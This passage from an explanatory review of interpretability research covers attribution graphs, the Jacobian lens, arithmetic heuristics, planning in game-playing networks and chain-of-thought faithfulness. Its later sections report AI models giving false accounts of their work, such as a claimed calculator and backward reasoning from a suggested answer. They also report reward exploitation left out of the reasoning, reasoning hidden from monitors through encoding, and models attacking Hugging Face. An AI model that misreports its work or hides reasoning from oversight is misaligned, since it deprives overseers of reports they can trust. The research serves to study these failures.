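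Unusual inputs make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals in the request. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand how a model handles prompts like this one.

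The graphs also don't explain why the model moves information from one position to another. They can only trace the movement, because the method holds attention fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head picks out the word that followed "Aunt" the last time.

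The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to whatever follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap makes the graph essentially useless. In this case they investigated further and found three features that seem to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but much of their account of how the model chose the answer is conjecture.

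A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are off, but the graph includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

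### Reading intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

An attribution graph requires a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by Anthropic researchers, introduced a more direct way to look for intermediate steps, called the *Jacobian lens*. It converts the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, immediately or later.

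An older tool, the logit lens, takes the running list of numbers at an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step to it, as if the layers in between did not exist. It works badly in early layers because models represent information differently at different depths. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do. If raising one number by 0.1 at some layer raises a number in the final layer by 0.3, the sensitivity is 3. A table of all such sensitivities is called a Jacobian. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues average this table over pairs of positions, with the effect measured at the same position or a later one, and over 1,000 prompts. They call the result *J*ℓ and calculate

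word probabilities = softmax(*U* × norm(*J*ℓ*h*)),

where *h* is the running list at that layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, *U* is the table that the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The averaging is important because on one prompt an activation might affect a word only through some peculiarity of the sentence. Over many prompts, these peculiarities mostly cancel out.

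The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, the lists included "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five.

To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers can swap the strengths of two of them. The lens gives every word a direction in the activations. If "spider" has strength 5 and "ant" has strength 0.5, the researchers set "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" this way changed the model's answer from eight legs, which is correct for a spider, to six, which is correct for an ant. As with "Sacramento", the new answer fits the inserted concept, so general damage to the computation is an unlikely explanation.

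A similar experiment shows a limit of the lens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe it in a commentary that Anthropic invited (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked about the passage, the model named its language as French, the word for hello as "Bonjour", and the old currency as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so it must also represent the language in some form that the swap didn't change.

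The directions that the lens identifies account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations. Anthropic says that when researchers blocked these directions, the model still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. The model may therefore be using concepts that the lens doesn't list. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. It also doesn't show how the concepts it lists are connected, so researchers still have to work out which ones led to which.

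Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights and reported this in the same commentary. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Repeating the method on a known circuit

Researchers outside Anthropic have also tested circuit tracing. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Anyone can now build graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a free program available on PyPI. The most useful test uses a task for which researchers already know part of the answer.

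Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in this model that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and checked the most influential features on about 100 versions of the prompt with other starting years.

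Of the relevant features found using the graph, the one with the strongest effect on the answer "18" tended to be active just before later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But it favoured completions above 12 whatever the starting year was. After "1790" it still favoured 62, even though a war that began in 1790 could not have ended in 1762. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found did adjust to the starting year. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and it favoured completions from about 10 to 30.

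Goodfire considers this a successful replication, and the method found sensible parts with little guidance. However, someone who had seen only the graph for 1711 could easily have labelled these features "greater than" and assumed they would have the same function for 1790.

### From one output to a general procedure

A graph explains one output on one prompt. To claim that a model has a general procedure for some task, researchers have to find the same features and connections across many prompts. This is difficult, partly because large transcoders split features finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs with no features in common may therefore show the same procedure, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they find as a lower bound.

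Comparing graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practised reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from one graph, before any follow-up experiments. AI systems could do some of this work. Barez and colleagues list automation as one of six research orientations in the field and propose guardrails for it. Ameisen and colleagues used automatic labels as a starting point but generally found human ones more reliable.

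Another approach is to read the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input, without using prompts. Interference makes these weights hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same running lists, two features can have a large weight between them even though they are never active together, and that connection then has no effect. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games were to apparently unrelated concepts.

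Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each weight by the earlier feature's average activation when the later one is active. A weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features are never active together, while a weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the earlier feature averages 4 when the later one is active. This made the connections of the game feature much easier to interpret. They also had some success with arithmetic, where they could restrict the analysis to features that are active on sums. But when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the filter tends to discard that connection as well. For example, it would hide the link between familiar names and the features for being unable to answer.

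## Is there one algorithm to find, or many partial rules?

Huang and colleagues recovered a three-line program for finding the most frequent symbol, but a large model may have no such program for a task. A model that adds might have learned one method that works for any two numbers, or many narrow rules that are each right some of the time and together usually favour the right answer. Researchers call such rules *heuristics*. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps to predict a model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. For "Is 900 metres longer than 2 kilometres?", "choose the larger unit" would be a heuristic, while converting both lengths to metres and comparing them would be the full rule.

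### Arithmetic from many weak rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where a model with only average activations scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

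About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, many plots showed simple patterns. One neuron is strongly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even.

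No single rule of this kind can pick out 158, but several together can. Suppose that three neurons each add one point to every answer that fits their rule:

| Rule | 148 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An automatic search matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. The standard was fairly loose, since the prompts that fit the heuristic had to overlap by only 60% with those that most activated the neuron. The 0.96 figure isn't a test of the labels either, because the circuit ran with its real activations. Neither figure shows that the rules as written would produce the right answers.

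The ablations are more direct evidence. Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the heuristic, and usually by less on other prompts. Accuracy fell only partly, which is what one would expect if other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

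The model's mistakes are also consistent with this account. The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues had expected wrong answers to come from a shortage of rules.

In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. In the small network that learned modular addition, by contrast, a general method displaced memorised answers. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) reports that models learning multiplication build up rules gradually, as in Pythia-6.9B, starting with shortcuts that depend on few input tokens and later adding more complex ones.

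### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. In the path that estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The nearest one to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This also suggests how the method would fail. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest candidate would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by exactly ten. (When asked, the model described the school method of carrying the one.)

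The last-digit path works like a stored table, which needs at most 100 entries because each number has ten possible last digits. Anthropic's researchers found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end. In a citation, it helped the model work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

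This rule covers only one pair of digits, but the model applies it in very different settings. The researchers also plotted such features for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots show when each feature is active, but not what share of the model's correct answers the two paths produce.

### Rules on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a move is legal if the new piece traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves, and it predicts which moves are legal next. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 times.

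Linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations, even though the network never receives a picture of the board. Editing the activations so that the probes read a different board changes the predicted moves to fit that board. The network therefore reconstructs the board and uses it to predict moves, but these results don't show how it does either.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for neurons that detect the 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which is high only if the neuron is active when its patterns are present and inactive otherwise. For 75.2% of the patterns, they found a neuron that scored above 0.99, though one neuron often covers several patterns that allow the same move. Removing such neurons from the middle and later layers lowered the probability of the corresponding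 move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%, so each neuron makes a small contribution to a specific move.

The network also seems to use rules to work out who owns each piece. One rule is roughly "if someone plays on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's". It goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues think the network has learned only independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it has a short algorithm as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such rules by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activations.

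The 1,036 patterns are all cases of the one-sentence rule for legal moves, as a count shows. From a corner, a trapped line can run in three directions and contain one to six pieces, which gives 18 patterns. Counting the same way from all 64 squares gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. The rule about A4 is different because it is sometimes false.

A reader of Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that a short program with loops can check which moves are legal, but the processor running it carries out a long series of local checks. If a network does all the checks at once, they no longer have an order, and its neurons would look like they follow many unrelated rules. Another reader noted that the obvious way to reconstruct the board is to replay up to 60 moves one after another, which eight layers can't do. Many rules working in parallel may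 be close to the best that this network could learn.

### Addition by rotation in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different description of arithmetic, although two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also among those that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They began with how the models represent numbers. Each number *a* has a position on a line and on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Nine quantities describe these positions:

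*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a helix. The circle for 10 gives the last digit, and the circle for 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A model could then add by rotation, as the small network for modular addition does. To add 36 and 59 on the circle for 10, it would turn six tenths of the way around and then nine tenths, which makes one and a half turns and ends at 5. On the circle for 100, it would turn 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of the way around, which ends at 95.

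The researchers tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with ones for the right number. Using the real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Values calculated from the nine-part helix formula raised it by 7.21, and values from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, although it did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

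In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities that rotation requires, but a stored table in which 6 and 9 give 5 would also reach the right point on the period-10 circle. They accept that rotation may be one method among several, and the evidence for it was weaker in their third model, Llama3.1-8B.

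### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. It normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but the network also plays well without the search, choosing a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network might be matching familiar arrangements of pieces to moves, or it might be computing what happens after a move. We can't tell which from good play alone, because both methods can produce the same move.

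Finding the future moves with a probe wouldn't show that the network uses them either. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board, but only deeper networks use that encoding to predict moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues therefore combined a probe with interventions. They used puzzles with a single best line of play, so they knew the player's current move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

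For the patching experiment, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's, to exclude changes that simple cues would detect. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations at the square where the player's *next* move would land had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of current move.

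They also found an attention head that passes information from that square back to the square where the current move lands. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares, and cutting only the one between these two squares often made the correct move much less likely. This square and this connection would have no obvious reason to matter so much if the network were only reacting to the present position. The probe could also predict the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position.

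Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of how moves change the board. The researchers used probes to find plans in the network's activations, observed how the plans formed, and confirmed with interventions that the plans affect its behavior.

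They also found that these plans appeared during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computation. This is further evidence of planning, since a fixed reaction would not improve with more computation. The process resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. A later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues also reports planning in Sokoban.

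Having a procedure for looking ahead doesn't guarantee that a network follows it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared as the network's choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Under similar criteria, the network solved 23,601. When they repeated the earlier experiments on the failed puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual.

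In 68.3% of these failures, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one without a check or capture. Its late layers increasingly favour safe positions, and pushing the activations against this preference recovered 71.7% of the failed puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference is sometimes useful. Sandmann and colleagues also calculated the targets that training would have used for the failed positions, and on average these put 93.1% of the weight on the right move. The preference probably helps the network in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

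### Do the findings conflict?

For arithmetic, much of the difference between the accounts comes from their level of description. Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the quantities those neurons take as input. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers is responding to position on the circle for 2, and one that favours answers ending in 8 is responding to position on the circle for 10. The two descriptions can both be true of GPT-J. Claude's two paths might also be rough readings of similar circles, but the experiments on Claude don't show this.

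The disagreement is over how a model combines the two numbers. An experiment could test this by placing the first number halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle for 10. If the model combines the numbers by rotation, the position of the sum should also shift by half a digit, but if it uses a table of digits, the sum should tend to jump from one digit to the next.

Whether a model learns one algorithm also depends on its task and training. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer specifically to add numbers digit by digit and report that they verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. A transformer can therefore learn an exact general procedure for addition. The experiments on the language models above used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. A finite set of rules could cover every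 sum of such numbers, so even perfect accuracy on them wouldn't show that a model has a method for numbers of any length.

The two kinds of procedure can also coexist, as they do in Leela. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would expect the network to play the winning move in all 8,648 puzzles it failed. A full explanation of its play has to include the preference for safety and when that preference overrides the look-ahead.

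An explanation can also be shorter if the reader accepts more error. GPT-J gets 80.5% of sums below 100 right, so "it adds the numbers" correctly predicts about four answers in five. Predicting the particular wrong answers takes much more detail. A description of the algorithm is enough for the verified adder, and it doesn't get longer as the numbers do. The one-sentence rule for Othello-GPT's legal-move detectors replaces a long list, but an exact account would also need to include the patterns that the neurons detect badly.

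Llama3-8B's method for addition falls between a short rule and a table of memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 neurons that are important for addition, whereas there are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000. Describing each neuron would take far fewer entries than listing every sum, but the description would still be thousands of times longer than the rule for addition. It would also have to include the strength of each neuron's effect, because the model's mistakes depend on small differences in total support.

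## Does a model's written reasoning explain its procedure?

An easier way to learn how a language model got an answer is to ask it, and many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, is in plain language, so it looks like an explanation of the model's procedure. How well it explains the procedure depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it describes the computation that produced the answer.

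### How training shapes the text

Researchers first got chains of thought by asking models for them. A model trained on human writing could imitate a worked solution, and it solved more problems when it did.

Developers also train *reasoning models* with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For example, if one attempt in four is right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below, so training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

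This training doesn't check whether a sentence is true or relevant. A sentence that contributed nothing to the solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many problems, such sentences should appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so training does little to remove them, much as it never changed the leftover weight in the smoke alarm.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares a model's written reasoning to its activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer. The written reasoning is therefore also learned, and on the selected-effects account its function is to lead to right answers, while informing a reader is at best a side effect. It stays readable largely because the model first learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training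 on final answers could make it less readable. Training the text directly, for example to be shorter or to look acceptable, could also make it less faithful to the computation behind the answer.

### Doing, reporting and accompanying

Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper writes down 282 and 1,410 and then adds them. The written numbers are part of the calculation, and most people would lose track without them. A model's text can *do* part of the computation in the same way. It can also *report* a computation in the activations, as when a person works out a sum mentally and then describes the method correctly. Or it can merely *accompany* the computation, without contributing to the answer or describing how the model reached it.

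A text can mix these roles from one sentence to the next. Distinguishing them matters because the usual tests detect different roles, and a text can pass one test and fail another.

### Claude's account of its own addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of its arithmetic. The model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer.

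Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, and separately learned to do arithmetic by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its methods. If this is right, a model's descriptions of its methods should be most misleading where those methods differ most from human ones, which is also where people most need an explanation.

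Even reasoning written before the answer can misdescribe how it was produced. Anthropic's researchers gave the same model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the prompt said that the user had already worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and giving that as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

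A reader could not distinguish these cases from the text alone, since each looks like an ordinary worked solution. The researchers needed the graph, or at least the experiment that varied the suggestion, to tell them apart. They also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the problems, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a known cause to the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

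Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. More reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

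*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the same six kinds of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor believed it. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. The reasoning acknowledged this in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

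Young also used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagree:

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
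| The question's data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why. Nearly every text mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A text can mention the opinion, claim to check it independently, and then argue for the same answer. Whether that counts as acknowledging the hint depends partly on the definition, and the choice of definition changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one method and first under the other.

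The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints also depends on the experiment. Young measured 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints the experiment used and how it judged acknowledgement.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because small changes to a prompt can change an answer. Moving a wrong option to first place produced 186 switches to it, compared with 650 for the hint about a previous conversation. If many of the 186 were accidental, a noticeable part of the 650 may have been too, and written reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases.

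The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. A simple keyword count found a reference to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, and for GPT-OSS-120B in 93% and none. Young interprets this as a sign that models suppress what their reasoning acknowledged. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, and a one-letter answer would leave out the hint along with everything else. In either case, a user who sees only that answer doesn't learn about the hint.

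Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the same question with the rivers swapped. If it writes a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments can't be what determined the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

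### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses false accounts with true but incomplete ones. Any short text about a computation spread over billions of weights has to leave things out, possibly including the hint.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the texts did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same texts.

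One test replaced a model's entire written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, it had depended at least partly on that text. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many of the settings tested, and for 60% in one.

In another test, researchers altered a model's weights to make it unlearn a single written step, then asked it to answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step described something that the model relies on even when it writes nothing, so writing the step is closer to reporting the reasoning than to carrying it out. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that the researchers could test contained such a step. However, unlearning may also remove related knowledge that was not in the text.

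They also sampled many texts for the same question and asked how often at least one in *k* would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this reached almost 90% at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the texts were merely incomplete. The measure is generous, however. If each text has a probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

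1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶,

which is already 0.9 when *p* is about 0.13. Someone who reads one text, as people normally do, would still miss the hint about seven times in eight. For hints hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

A hint can change a model's answer directly, or it can change the model's written reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate these routes, a researcher can give the model the original question, without the hint, together with reasoning that it wrote under the hint's influence. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the reasoning carried the influence. In their most useful result, Zaman and Srivastava found that texts which never mentioned the hint carried part of its effect. Such a text contains an argument that helped to produce the answer, but it omits why the model wrote that argument and not another, which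 readers need to know when deciding whether to trust the answer.

### Changing the steps

Experiments with hints test whether the written reasoning omits one particular cause of the answer. Researchers also change the written steps to find out which ones affect the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

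Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this sentence by sentence. They used a reasoning model with 48 layers and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in a solution, they let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote something else in its place. They kept only replacements with a different meaning and compared the final answers. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

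the sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is an answer's probability without the sentence and *q* is its probability with it. Suppose that only right and wrong count as different answers. A sentence that raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 80% scores 0.38, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% scores only 0.02.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started towards an answer of 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the number's leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The chance of ending at 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. It then got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20,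 and eventually wrote down the reason.

An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, would have missed the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model had written only that it would do a conversion. Across the ten problems, this test favoured sentences that carry out calculations. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step, because once the plan is in place, the model will usually produce the calculations anyway.

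These results are good evidence that some sentences influence the model's answer. Bogdan and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they come from ten problems chosen because the model was unsure of them, where such influence is more likely to appear. On an easy problem, the activations might determine the answer before the model writes its first sentence. Like ablation of attention heads, their method can also understate a sentence's importance, because a model that loses one step may reach the same conclusion by another.

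A sentence in a model's written reasoning can affect the answer through something other than its meaning. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that models can hide reasoning steps inside text that appears to be about something else. For instance, a model could record a yes or a no by choosing between two synonyms. The sentence would then help with the computation but mislead readers, and replacing it would show only that it affected the answer.

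### Tasks too long for one pass

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect that on hard enough tasks, a model must do part of its reasoning in the text. When a transformer produces a token, information passes through its layers once, from first to last. Later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones, and only the written token returns to the first layer, as part of the input for the next pass.

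Suppose a calculation has 480 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each takes one layer. The 48-layer model can complete at most 48 steps in a pass. It therefore needs at least ten passes, and the written tokens have to serve as working memory that carries intermediate results from each pass to the next, like the 282 and 1,410 on paper.

This argument shows that the text contains some information about the calculation, but not that people can read that information. To support readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models trained on human language tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. The argument also doesn't show that the text contains all the relevant reasoning. A model could write out a long calculation in full but determine in its activations what to use the result for.

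They therefore distinguish tasks on which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely *tends* to. Most hint experiments belong to the second group. Picking the option that a professor recommended takes few steps, so the model can do it without writing anything about the professor. A model that rarely mentions the hint on those tests may still write informative reasoning on much harder tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Scott Emmons and colleagues in which harder tasks did force models to reveal their reasoning. But few people know in advance which tasks a given model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such tasks grows as models improve.

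### Explaining an answer and watching for trouble

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They aren't necessary because a model can compute an answer without writing anything, and researchers can study that computation in other ways. A convincing chain of thought also isn't sufficient, because it may have little to do with what produced the answer, as with the invented calculator. Barez and colleagues want researchers to check the text against the model's internal computation before relying on it.

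The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Korbak and colleagues agree that the text is an incomplete account, but they defend *monitoring*, in which an automatic system reads the text and flags signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can be useful even if it misses a lot of misbehaviour, because models that exploit a flaw in a test often write that they are about to do so. An explanation has to meet a higher standard, since one missing cause can make it wrong. An alarming sentence in a chain of thought is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

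Monitoring has already mattered in practice. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could piece together what happened when several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

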